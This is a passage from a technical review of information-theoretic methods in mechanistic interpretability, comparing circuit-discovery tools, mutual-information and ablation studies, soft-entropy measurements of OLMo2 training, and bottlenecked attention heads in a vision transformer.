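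They give less weight to the small circuits because the small circuits found by every method diverged strongly from the complete model. That is a reasonable concern about faithfulness, but 45 heads are nearly a third of the model, and researchers who want to understand a circuit usually want a smaller one. On this task, Gaussian noise does better only when a fairly large number of heads is selected.

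The evaluation also uses corrupted prompts. To test a circuit, Bian and colleagues replace the activations of all other heads with values from prompts that contain different names (for IOI) or a starting year ending in 01 (for Greater-Than). This tests all the methods in the same way, but during IBCircuit's training, every head transmits a mixture of signal and noise. A gate's final value therefore shows how well the output survives noise in that head when all the others are noisy too, which differs from the conditions under which the circuit is tested.

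### An independent comparison

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues released the CircuitKIT library in July 2026 with their paper, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The library includes their own implementation of IBCircuit. They compared six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the sparsity set to remove 30% of the components. The six include EAP-GP, a variant of EAP that adapts the path along which it averages gradients, and CD-T, which splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. Like IBCircuit, CD-T needs only clean prompts.

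The faithfulness score is

(circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference: that of the circuit, of the full model on corrupted prompts and of the full model on clean prompts. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the behaviour. The first column of scores replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, and the second replaces it with zeros. The third gives the share of 15 heads from the published circuit that appear among the method's 15 highest-scoring components.

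| Method | Corrupted activations | Zeros | Published heads found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 |

IBCircuit came fifth of six with corrupted activations and third with zeros, and found five of the 15 heads, although it was the best method on IOI in the original results. One possible reason is that corrupted activations favour methods that used corrupted prompts to find the circuit. The three EAP methods used corrupted prompts, and all scored 1.00. ACDC also used them but scored low, which Seth and colleagues attribute to fixing the number of components, since ACDC normally determines the size of its circuit itself.

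The comparison doesn't refute the original experiments, because it used one random seed and a different implementation. It also ranked feed-forward layers together with heads, whereas the original node version selects only heads. CD-T found none of the published heads, yet its circuit preserved the behaviour well by both measures, which shows again why overlap is a poor test.

Seth and colleagues also tested IBCircuit's main advantage, that it doesn't need corrupted prompts, by giving it only the clean prompts from a dataset that includes both. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to judge whether requests were harmful. The circuit kept 70% of the units and gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90, against 0.87 for the complete model. This shows that the method runs without paired prompts. But a circuit that large is an easy test, and they report no comparison between it and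 a random selection of the same size.

Removing components permanently is a harder test. Seth and colleagues used each method's scores to choose 30% of the heads and feed-forward blocks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pruned them, and measured the model's accuracy on yes/no questions. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 11 before pruning.

| Method of selection | Accuracy retained | Perplexity |
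|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on the loss) | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |

IBCircuit preserved task performance better than any other circuit method, but not better than Taylor, a standard pruning criterion. It also damaged general language ability more than the EAP methods did, possibly because its gates learn from one task. These results come from a single model, task and seed.

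The advantage did not carry over to fine-tuning. Over 16 combinations of models and selection methods, Seth and colleagues found that choosing which components to train by score was on average no better than choosing at random. When they trained only the 30% of components that IBCircuit ranked highest, though, accuracy on the same kind of questions reached 69.7%, against 66.7% for a random 30%. The method is also harder to apply to large models, because their implementation trains all the gates on a single batch and its memory use grows with the model. They ran the six-method comparison only on GPT-2 small.

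## Does a component that carries information also affect the output?

If a neuron copies the label Y, a fair coin, but all its outgoing weights are zero, it carries 1 bit about Y, the maximum possible. Ablating it still changes nothing, because no other part of the network receives its activation. Conversely, an input to an xor can carry 0 bits about the result by itself and still affect it. I(T_S;Y) is computed from activations in an undisturbed network, so it can't distinguish components that affect the output from those that don't. Learned bottlenecks can respond to this difference because they disturb the network.

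*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes the dead-end neuron and a case that is harder to detect than xor. One neuron holds a fair coin flip M, which is 0 or 1. Another holds W, which is 0 or −2 with equal probability, independently of M. A ReLU neuron adds the two to produce the network's output. When W is 0 the output equals M, and when W is −2 the output is always 0, so the output carries 0.31 bits about M. Fixing W at 0 raises this to 1 bit. Yet W carries no information about M, and adds none to what the first neuron holds. W does carry 0.31 bits about the output, so whether a measurement detects W can depend on which variable is chosen as the target.

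Such examples rule out a general theorem in either direction. The information a component carries might still correlate with its effect on the output in most trained networks, and several groups have tested this by ablation.

### Removing neurons in order of information

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, concluded that what a unit encodes about the class is a poor guide to its importance. They set single units to zero (neurons in a digit classifier, whole feature maps in convolutional networks) and compared the effect on the test loss with the unit's class selectivity:

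selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its mean activation for all other classes. The rank correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was only 0.095 for the digit classifier. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective feature maps tended to have less effect. A unit with a little information about every class has low selectivity, so Morcos and colleagues repeated their analyses with mutual information and got similar results.

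Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, examined this claim more closely. They trained fully connected networks with ReLU and sigmoid activations on three image datasets. The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and those for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. Networks were trained with no regularisation, with weight decay, with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), or with both dropout and batch normalisation (which rescales each neuron's values over a batch of examples). Each result is an average over 50 networks with different starting weights, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

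They reduced each neuron to one bit, which records whether its activation exceeds a threshold (0 for ReLU, 0.5 for sigmoid). With two activation values and ten classes, counting is reliable, and finer quantisation hardly changed the ranking of the neurons. From the counts they computed each neuron's entropy H(T), its mutual information I(T;Y), and a third score:

KL selectivity = the largest value of D(p(t|y) ‖ p(t)) over all classes y

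KL selectivity is higher for neurons that single out one class. With ten equally common digits, a neuron active only for 3s carries 0.47 bits of information about the digit but has a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits. A neuron active for five of the ten digits scores 1 bit on both measures, so the two measures rank these neurons in opposite orders.

Amjad and colleagues then set more and more neurons to zero, starting with the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring, and tracked the error on test images. If a score reflects importance, removing low-scoring neurons first should raise the error less than removing neurons at random. They preferred this to removing single neurons because large networks are so redundant that losing one neuron often has almost no effect.

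When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together by mutual information, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was slight in networks trained with weight decay and much larger in those trained with dropout. But when the neurons of each layer were ranked separately in ReLU networks, removing those with little information generally did less damage than random removal, and removing those with a lot did more.

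The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or changes sign when the groups are combined. The invented numbers in this table show how it works.

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class | Accuracy lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 bits | 4 points |
| B | 1 | 0.3 bits | 8 points |
| C | 2 | 0.6 bits | 1 point |
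| D | 2 | 0.8 bits | 2 points |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but across both layers, the two most informative neurons matter least. In the real networks, first-layer neurons mostly extracted general features that individually carried little information about the class but that the second layer needed. Second-layer neurons were individually informative and often redundant. Removing neurons by a ranking across the whole network therefore eliminated almost all of the first layer before any of the second, especially after training with dropout. The data-processing inequality allows single neurons in the second layer to be more informative than those in the first, because it limits only the information in whole layers.

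The number of neurons a layer could lose also varied greatly. In one set of CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the third hidden layer's 250 neurons were active. Removing them left the networks unable to classify, while removing all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons to destroy performance, although keeping 100 of these was enough to preserve it.

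Even within a layer, the link between information and effect on the output was very weak in sigmoid networks, and the results were inconclusive for networks trained with batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues normally used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, so although Simpson's paradox is a convincing explanation for the fully connected ReLU networks, it may not fully account for the negative correlation on CIFAR-10.

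### Information that passes through a set of neurons

A dead-end neuron scores highly because I(T;Y) ignores the output. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, use a measure that includes the label, the output and the neurons together. They divide a hidden layer into a set S and the rest, and define the relay information of S as

I_R(S) = I(Y;Ŷ;T_S | T_rest)

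The three-way information I(Y;Ŷ;T) is I(Y;Ŷ) − I(Y;Ŷ|T), the part of the information shared by label and output that T accounts for. If the full hidden layer determines the output, nothing remains once both T_S and T_rest are known, and the definition reduces to

I_R(S) = I(Y;Ŷ | T_rest)

Relay information is then what the output still reveals about the label to someone who already knows every neuron outside S. For a network that always gets a fair-coin label right, four simple layers give these values:

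| Neurons 1 and 2 | I_R of neuron 1 | I_R of neuron 2 | I_R of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of Y; dead end unrelated to Y | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two inputs to an xor | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two working copies of Y | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Working copy of Y; dead-end copy of Y | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The measure handles xor correctly, but the last row shows a weakness. Hintze and Adami condition on the other neurons so that idle neurons that copy a working one do not add to the total. But conditioning on an idle copy also removes the working neuron's contribution, so only an intervention can distinguish the working neuron from its copy.

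A quick search for the most important neurons starts with the whole layer and repeatedly drops the neuron whose removal loses the least relay information. For 20 neurons, this takes 210 calculations instead of about a million. On a desktop computer, the search took 30 seconds and an exhaustive one took 24 hours. Fewer than 0.9% of the possible sets carried more information than the one the quick search found. The search can give misleading results when neurons are redundant. If a set of three neurons and a separate set of two each carry all the information, removing any one of the five loses nothing, so which set survives is a matter of chance.

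Hintze and Adami tested the method on two digit classifiers with 20 hidden tanh neurons each. They trained one in the usual way, to 96% accuracy. They assembled the other, a control, from ten small networks, each trained to recognise a single digit with two hidden neurons, so they knew in advance which pair served which digit. They sorted each neuron's activations into two clusters and measured relay information separately for each digit. Twenty binary neurons have over a million possible patterns, but the measured entropy of the hidden layer was about 3.32 bits. This is far below 15.9 bits, the most that 60,000 images could produce, which suggests that counting patterns was adequate.

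In the control, the method correctly identified the pairs, apart from some sampling noise. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many neurons, and many of the neurons that relayed it were not essential on their own.

Hintze and Adami then knocked out sets of neurons by setting them to zero. Larger sets usually carry more information and also do more damage when removed, so they used a regression that included both set size and relay information. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the control and at least 45% in the ordinary network, and it was a much better predictor than set size. Their F-statistic is very large, but it probably overstates the certainty, because sets drawn from the same 20 neurons overlap heavily and are not independent observations. The difference between 75% and 45% is more informative, because it means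 relay information predicted damage better in the control, whose structure they had built in by hand.

### Choosing which connections to prune

Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether information can guide a specific repair. A network may learn to predict income, say, partly from a person's sex, and an engineer may want to remove this dependence while keeping the predictions accurate. For any message M, such as the true label or the protected attribute, they define the flow at a neuron v as

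F_M(v) = the largest value of I(M;T_v | T_S) over all sets S of neurons in the same layer

Taking the largest value ensures that an xor input counts. All outgoing connections of a neuron transmit the same activation, so to tell them apart Venkatesh and colleagues multiply the flow by the size of the connection's weight:

F_M(connection) = |w| × F_M(v)

This weighting correctly gives a dead-end neuron's connections zero flow. They describe the weighting as heuristic, and it shares a drawback with fixed noise. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions changes the flow on its connections but not the network's function.

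They estimated the information by training classifiers to predict M from the activations. If M is a balanced yes/no message and a classifier has accuracy a, the activations carry at least 1 − h(1 − a) bits about M, the same formula as in the earlier example of the neuron that matched a coin. They estimated conditional mutual information as the difference between two of these lower bounds, but such a difference is not a bound. It can be negative, in which case they set it to zero.

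They trained 100 networks on each of several problems. One used artificial data in which two of three features were biased. Another used 1994 US census records, selected so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes, with sex as the protected attribute. A third required the network to separate the digits 4 and 9 from 5 and 8, and the "protected attribute" was whether the digit was even. They removed one connection at a time and compared its flow with the change in accuracy or bias, where bias reflects how well the output predicts the protected attribute. A negative correlation means that removing connections with more flow tended to cause a larger fall in accuracy or bias.

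| Data | Hidden layers | Label flow and accuracy, layer by layer | Attribute flow and bias, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1 | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census | 1 | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census | 2 | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Digits | 5 | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

Flow was a moderate to good predictor in the early layers of the small networks, but a poor one in their last layer. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that this is because two output neurons encode a single yes/no answer, so one can make up for damage to the other. In the deeper digit network, flow predicted almost nothing. They attribute this to the small effect of any single connection in a larger network. However, they also used a cruder estimator for that network, based only on correlations, which had failed on the artificial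 data.

Pruning several connections or neurons at once worked better. Venkatesh and colleagues gradually weakened those with the highest ratio of attribute flow to label flow. On the artificial data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy fell by about 2. When they reversed the ranking, accuracy fell and bias rose. The digit network showed a similar trade-off, but they had to prune more of it. In a test on the census data, random pruning gave results between those of the two rankings.

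They answer yes to the question in their title, and for small networks the evidence supports them. For single connections, it is less clear how much of the success comes from information, because the score includes the weight, and removing a large weight tends to have a large effect whatever it transmits. The comparisons with the reversed ranking and random pruning do not separate the effect of information from that of weight size. The results for whole neurons are better evidence, since that ranking uses no weights, and pruning neurons generally worked better than pruning connections.

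### Information from a shared input

Two components can also have high mutual information without being connected, which is a problem when tracing connections within a circuit. Suppose one group of neurons detects umbrellas, another detects wet streets, and no connection leads from either group to the other. The groups still share information because photographs with umbrellas often show wet streets. Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause, here the input, makes two variables depend on each other.

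Conditioning on the input removes the confounding but also everything else. In an ordinary network the input X determines the activations B and C of any two components, so

I(B;C|X) = 0

This holds even if B is C's only input. Subtracting the three-way information I(X;B;C) from I(B;C) does not help either, because the difference is the same conditional information, I(B;C|X).

The problem is most obvious when the components belong to different networks. In a short research sprint, a small team trained 20 networks to return the first of five input bits and 20 to return a fixed but randomly chosen bit for each of the 32 possible inputs. The team wanted to know when two networks do the same thing internally, and scored each pair of layers by

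information ratio = I(B;C) / H(B,C)

The ratio is 1 if each layer's activations determine the other's. The team expected the memorising networks to resemble one another more closely, because memorising means storing a table, while there are many ways to copy a bit. The memorising networks did share slightly more information at the low end, but the graphs were too messy to support a conclusion.

The team gave several reasons for its failure. It had chosen almost arbitrarily how close two activations must be to count as equal and how low the loss must be for training to count as finished. The similarity score, an average of the ratio over all pairs of layers, did not reach its maximum even when the team compared a network with itself. The team also had not worked out beforehand which results would count against its theory. It considered the outcome stronger evidence against the experiment than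 against the theory.

This ratio is also unlikely to reveal much for a simpler reason. Layers usually keep all 5 bits of such an input, even with random weights. Any two layers that do so have a ratio of 1, whatever they compute and even if they belong to different networks. The ratio can fall below 1 only when a layer merges inputs, and whether inputs count as merged depends on the chosen tolerance. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against information-theoretic analysis in general, but a good warning about this use of it.

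### Measuring under interventions

A proposed remedy is to break the link between B and the input. An experimenter runs the network on an input but replaces B with a value b drawn at random from B's usual distribution, and then records C. Let p(c|do(b)) be the distribution of C over all inputs when the experimenter forces B to equal b. The interventional mutual information is

I_do(B;C) = Σ p(b) p(c|do(b)) log₂ [p(c|do(b)) / p_do(c)]

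where p_do(c) is the average of p(c|do(b)) over the values of b. This is ordinary mutual information, measured in the altered network. If B has no influence on C, forcing its value changes nothing and the result is zero.

This version can still miss an influence that depends on the input. But X no longer determines B, so conditioning on the input is useful again. In the table, the input is a fair coin A, and B normally copies it.

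| How the network computes C | I(B;C) | I(B;C given A) | I_do(B;C) | I_do(B;C given A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A, ignores B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Copies B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A and B (1 only if both are 1) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.5 bits |
| A xor B | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Ordinary mutual information can't distinguish the first three rows. The last column separates the case without influence from the others, but it requires many more runs because the experimenter must try several values of B on each input.

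The bottom row also shows a flaw in the remedy, which is that intervening can put the network in states it never reaches by itself. In normal operation B always equals A, so A xor B is always 0 and carries no information to later layers. The intervention makes A and B differ half of the time, and the full bit of measured influence comes from the network's response to that mismatch. Drawing b from B's usual distribution makes each value of B realistic, but not its combination with the rest of the network. Training never shaped how the network responds to such combinations, so the measured influence may have little to do with its normal behaviour. The original proposal expressed uncertainty about which values to use, and tested the measure only on a thought experiment with coin tosses.

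The effect of ordinary ablation also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's output. A neuron that always outputs 1 carries no information, yet setting it to 0 shifts the input of every neuron it feeds, as a change in their biases would. Replacing it with its mean changes nothing. A tanh neuron that is almost always near −1 or 1 rarely outputs 0, so setting it to 0 puts it in an unusual state. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its mean did more harm than replacing it with zero. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. In their networks, the less harmful choice depended on the activation function, the regularisation and the order in which they removed the neurons. The replacement value is therefore one possible cause when ablation and mutual information disagree about a neuron's importance.

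### What drives a neuron and what it drives

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two perspectives without removing anything. They asked which neurons in a layer belong together, and measured the similarity of every pair in four ways. Two of the measures are upstream, meaning that they depend on how inputs drive the neurons: the covariance of the two activations across the dataset, and how similarly the neurons respond to small changes in the input. The other two are downstream, and depend on how the neurons drive the output. For neurons i and j with activations h_i and h_j, one of these is

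similarity = | average over inputs of (∂y/∂h_i) · (∂y/∂h_j) |

where y is the list of the network's ten output scores. The other uses the second derivative of the loss with respect to both activations. Each measure also had a normalised version, which made eight in all. None is mutual information, but covariance likewise records which activations vary together.

Two neurons can easily respond to the same input feature but affect different outputs. For example, both might respond to the same curved stroke, while one raises the score for 3 and the other lowers the score for 7.

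Lange and colleagues trained 270 digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, varying the regularisation, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. For each measure, they grouped the neurons in every layer to maximise similarity within groups and minimise it between them. The upstream measures largely agreed with one another about the groups, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other, although the researchers had expected broad agreement across all the measures. Training brought the two families only slightly closer together. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas the upstream measures came to agree only through training.

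Dropout made the groups much more distinct by turning neurons within a group into near-copies of one another. Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would instead spread functions over many neurons and blur the groups. Measuring information and ablating single neurons will give different results for these near-copies, because each one carries the information, but the others can still supply it when one is removed.

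These results come from small networks and one dataset, and the downstream measures use derivatives, which describe only tiny changes. Suppose a neuron strongly inhibits a ReLU neuron in the next layer and has no other outgoing connections. The derivative of the output with respect to the first neuron's activation is zero, because the ReLU neuron stays inactive when the inhibition weakens slightly. Removing the first neuron could still activate the ReLU neuron and change the output.

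## What has been measured in transformers?

Most experiments described so far used small image classifiers. Transformers are harder to measure because their activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and each position in the text has its own state. One recent study handles this by measuring whole language models coarsely, and another by rebuilding a small image model so that every attention head has a finite, measurable capacity.

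### Clustering the states of single tokens

In an early study, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured how much the vector at one position still reveals about the token there as it moves up through the layers. They trained the same small transformer on next-word prediction, masked-word prediction and translation. Binning each neuron was not feasible with 512 neurons per layer, so they collected the states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted these states into 10,000 clusters and treated the cluster number as the activation.

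In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. In the translation model, information about the current token fell much less steeply. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The recovery is possible because the state at one position also receives information from other positions.

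When these estimates fall, the clusters mix different tokens more, which can happen even if each exact state still identifies its token. Voita and colleagues also considered mutual information hard to estimate from finite samples, so they checked their findings with canonical correlation analysis, which measures linear relations between two sets of activations.

### Soft entropy

Clustering takes a lot of computation for large models. OLMo2 32B, an open language model, has 64 layers with 5,120 dimensions each, and a study of its training would have to fit new clusters for every layer of about 150 saved versions. Conklin and colleagues use soft entropy, an estimator that uses random directions instead of fitted clusters and takes less computation. Conklin introduced it in a doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025).

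1. Rescale every activation vector t to length 1, which keeps only its direction.
2. Draw m random directions w₁, …, w_m, uniformly over the sphere. Conklin and colleagues use 100.
3. Compute the cosine between the activation and each direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Turn the cosines into probabilities with a softmax:

p(j|t) = exp(cos(t,w_j)/ε) / Σ_k exp(cos(t,w_k)/ε)

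5. Average these probabilities over all activations in a layer and take the entropy of the result, H(J), where J is the number of the direction.
6. Repeat step 5 for the activations that share a label x, such as all occurrences of one token. The estimate is

I(X;J) = H(J) − Σ p(x) H(J|X = x)

The temperature ε sets how sharply the probabilities favour the nearest directions. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the four fixed directions are right, up, left and down, and ε = 0.5. An activation that points right gets probabilities of 0.776, 0.105, 0.014 and 0.105, which have an entropy of 1.05 bits. If the activation of another, equally common token points left, the average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1.74 bits, so the estimate is 0.69 bits. The true information is 1 bit, because the activation always identifies the token. Halving ε raises the estimate to 0.96 bits. But if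 the two activations are only 10 degrees apart, the estimate at ε = 0.5 is 0.005 bits, although the true information is still 1 bit.

The estimate is the exact mutual information I(X;J) between the label X and a direction J drawn at random with the probabilities from step 4. J depends on X only through the activation T, so by the data-processing inequality, I(X;J) is a lower bound on I(X;T), apart from sampling error. The estimate cannot exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

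In the thesis, Conklin tested the estimator on normally distributed data with 16 to 256 dimensions. It was more accurate than binning and slightly less accurate than clustering, particularly in higher dimensions. These tests measured the entropy of a single distribution, not its mutual information with a label, and they required converting between two kinds of entropy, which may add errors.

### Setting the temperature

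Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to any given vector. The cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.014 for OLMo2 32B. With the same ε for all models, the softmax would become nearly uniform in large models, and their activations would seem to be spread evenly in every direction. Conklin and colleagues therefore adjust the temperature to the dimension:

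ε ≈ 1/√(2d ln m)

Dividing the cosines by this value gives scores with a standard deviation of √(2 ln m) in any dimension. For 100 directions, this is about 3.03, so a direction whose cosine is one standard deviation above average gets about 21 times the weight of an average direction.

In the thesis, Conklin used a fixed temperature to compare Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Entropy per layer rose steadily with model size. But when Conklin split each layer into pieces of 32 dimensions and averaged their entropies, the largest model scored almost the same as the smallest. The comparison between models thus depended on how the estimator handled dimension. The calibration removes the most obvious cause of this dependence, though it can't guarantee that equal scores mean equal information.

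### Replacing the context with short labels

Most long contexts occur only once, so nobody can estimate H(J|X = x) for each of them. Conklin and colleagues instead give each state an input label, the last one to four tokens, and an output label, the same number of tokens that follow in the real text. The output label is therefore a target Y rather than the model's prediction Ŷ. In "Mary gave John a drink", the state at "John" has the input label "John" and the output label "a" at the token level. At the bigram level, the labels are "gave John" and "a drink". The state is always the vector at one position.

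They call information about the input label complexity and information about the output label expressivity. Their summary statistic is

optimality = I(T;Y) / I(X;T)

They treat a ratio of 1 as the limit, which they call the information bottleneck bound. If X were the whole context, the state would be a function of X, and the data-processing inequality would keep the ratio at or below 1. When X is a short label, such as the current token, the ratio can exceed 1, so 1 is a useful reference but not a limit. For example, let the previous and current tokens be independent fair coin flips, A and B, and let the next token always repeat A. A state that keeps only A carries 1 bit about the next token and 0 bits about the current one.

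A different problem with longer labels is that their rarity can inflate optimality. If every four-token label occurred only once, both conditional entropies would equal the average entropy of a single state's probabilities. Complexity and expressivity would be equal, so optimality would be exactly 1 for any model, trained or not. Conklin and colleagues find that optimality increases with label length, and suggest that the text before and after a position becomes more alike at that scale. Rare labels could account for part of the increase. Conklin and colleagues warn that the four-token estimates are noisy, and base most comparisons on labels of up to three tokens, for which the estimates settle by about 5,000 text samples.

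### The training path of OLMo2

Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 texts from C4, a large crawl of the web, through saved versions of OLMo2 7B. At the token level, complexity and expressivity both rose early in training. Complexity then slowly fell while expressivity stayed about the same, so the model moved towards the line. This second phase began as the model's prediction loss started to level off. With three- and four-token labels, complexity and expressivity both fell in the second phase.

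The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model also went through the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line. Conklin and colleagues conclude that smaller models struggle to compress. Results from other model families suggest that the amount of training data also matters. Pythia 1.4B showed both phases, whereas Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 4 trillion used for the smallest OLMo2 model.

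The two phases in OLMo2 7B also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, and with texts from two other datasets, so they probably don't depend on one set of random directions or on C4. They could still depend on the estimator, which was the same in all the tests.

### Compression without merging prompts

These results can be reconciled with the theorem that language models almost never map two prompts to the same state. If the exact final state identifies the whole prompt, it also identifies the last token, so the true information about that token stays constant throughout training. But the estimator uses only 100 blurred directions. As the activations for two tokens turn towards each other, the estimate can fall almost to zero even though the activations remain distinct, as in the example with activations 10 degrees apart.

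The fall in complexity is therefore a change in geometry, in which directions in the model's space separate the current token less clearly. The binned measurements in the dispute over compression also reflected geometry. Such a change can still matter, because widely separated directions may be easier for later layers and simple probes to use. Despite the paper's title, *Learning is Forgetting*, the change does not show that the information can no longer be recovered.

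### From whole models to one head

Conklin and colleagues divide each layer's entropies by log 100, which scales them to between 0 and 1, and then average over all layers. The highest token complexity among the open models they examined was 0.15. That corresponds to an average of 1 bit per layer, not 15% of the information in the text. The same average could result from every layer carrying 1 bit, or from half of them carrying 2 bits and the rest none. It also doesn't show how much information the layers carry together, because they may all hold the same bit.

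Rescaling the vectors in step 1 makes the estimate independent of their overall size, which is an advantage over adding noise of a fixed strength. But the estimate can still change if one neuron's activations are multiplied by ten, or if the same large vector is added to every activation. Adding such a vector makes all the activations point in nearly the same direction, so the estimate falls even though the information is unchanged.

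In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin explains the choice to measure entire models by arguing that large distributed systems are difficult to understand from their parts alone. The estimator would also run on a single head. A researcher would record the head's output vector, set ε for its dimension (about 0.029 for 128 dimensions) and skip the averaging over layers.

Vector length would then become a more serious problem. A head that contributes little at some position may write a vector close to zero, which step 1 stretches to the same length as a strong output. Its direction then counts fully in the estimate even though the original vector hardly affects the residual stream. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues instead recorded only the length of each head's output, but a complete measurement would need both length and direction.

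### Links with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models from six families. They correlated the models' information estimates with their average scores on six benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. To estimate preference information, they took pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which raters had preferred one answer, and measured how much information the states contain about whether an answer was the preferred one.

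| Measure | Rank correlation with average score | Rank correlation with instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (token level) | −0.38 | not reported |
| Expressivity (token level) | 0.08 | not reported |
| Optimality (token level) | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Preference information | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The correlation of 0.76 is high for a measure that doesn't use the benchmark questions. But Conklin and colleagues point out that preferred answers in this dataset are often more correct or more relevant. A model whose states separate good answers from bad ones would probably do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models in the same family also share much of their data and design, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would.

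Post-training can change preference information. Instruction-tuned Llama models had more of it than their base versions. Among the Gemma models, this increase was consistent only in the newest, Gemma 3. Conklin and colleagues report that complexity changed little, and suggest that pretraining sets the overall compression while post-training changes which information the model keeps.

### A noisy channel in every head

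Murphy's *From independent patches to coordinated attention* makes the information in each head finite by changing the network. The model is ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 12 layers of three heads each. It divides a picture into 196 square patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. Without attention, the network would evaluate each patch separately and average the results.

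Murphy inserts a small encoder and decoder after each of the 36 heads, just before the head's output enters the residual stream. For every patch, the encoder turns the head's output into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of several numbers. The network draws these numbers at random from the corresponding normal distributions, and the decoder reconstructs the head's output from them. Each number costs

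½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

This is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the encoder produces μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every patch, the divergence is zero and the decoder receives only noise, so the head transmits no information.

As in IBCircuit, the average penalty is an upper bound on the information that passes through the channel, and it can be far above the true amount when a head sends only a few distinct messages. Training minimises the classification loss plus β times the total penalty over all heads and patches, which pushes heads towards sending the same message with a lower penalty.

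Murphy trained networks with different values of β on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes:

| Network | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|
| No attention | 69.2% |
| About 0.1 nats per patch | 1 to 2 points higher |
| About 1 nat per patch | about 2 points higher again |
| Ordinary ViT-Tiny | 78.2% |

Over much of the range, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the measured information, so each of the first few nats raised accuracy far more than each later one. A tenth of a nat per patch adds up to about 20 nats, or 28 bits, over the whole picture. This total counts a message twice if two heads send it. Because a patch can attend to itself, the total may also include information that was already there.

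Attention between patches also made their predictions more alike. Murphy measured the variety of the patches' individual predictions by 1/Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of patches that predict class c. The result is 1 if all patches predict the same class and 4 if they are split evenly among four. Without attention, it often exceeded 50 for a single picture.

### What the first heads transmit

A high penalty on communication switched most heads off. Murphy counted a head as active if it used more than 0.01 nats on at least one patch. Of the 36 heads, one was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01.

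The only head still active at β = 10 was in the last layer and used one number per patch. Photographs with extreme values suggested that it marked patches belonging to a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 patches and pasted copies of each into 4, 16 or 64 other places in its picture. The head's message shifted further with more copies. A similar head at β = 4 responded in the same way, but another active head in that network did not. The copying experiment is stronger evidence than the photographs because it varies the repetition without changing the patch.

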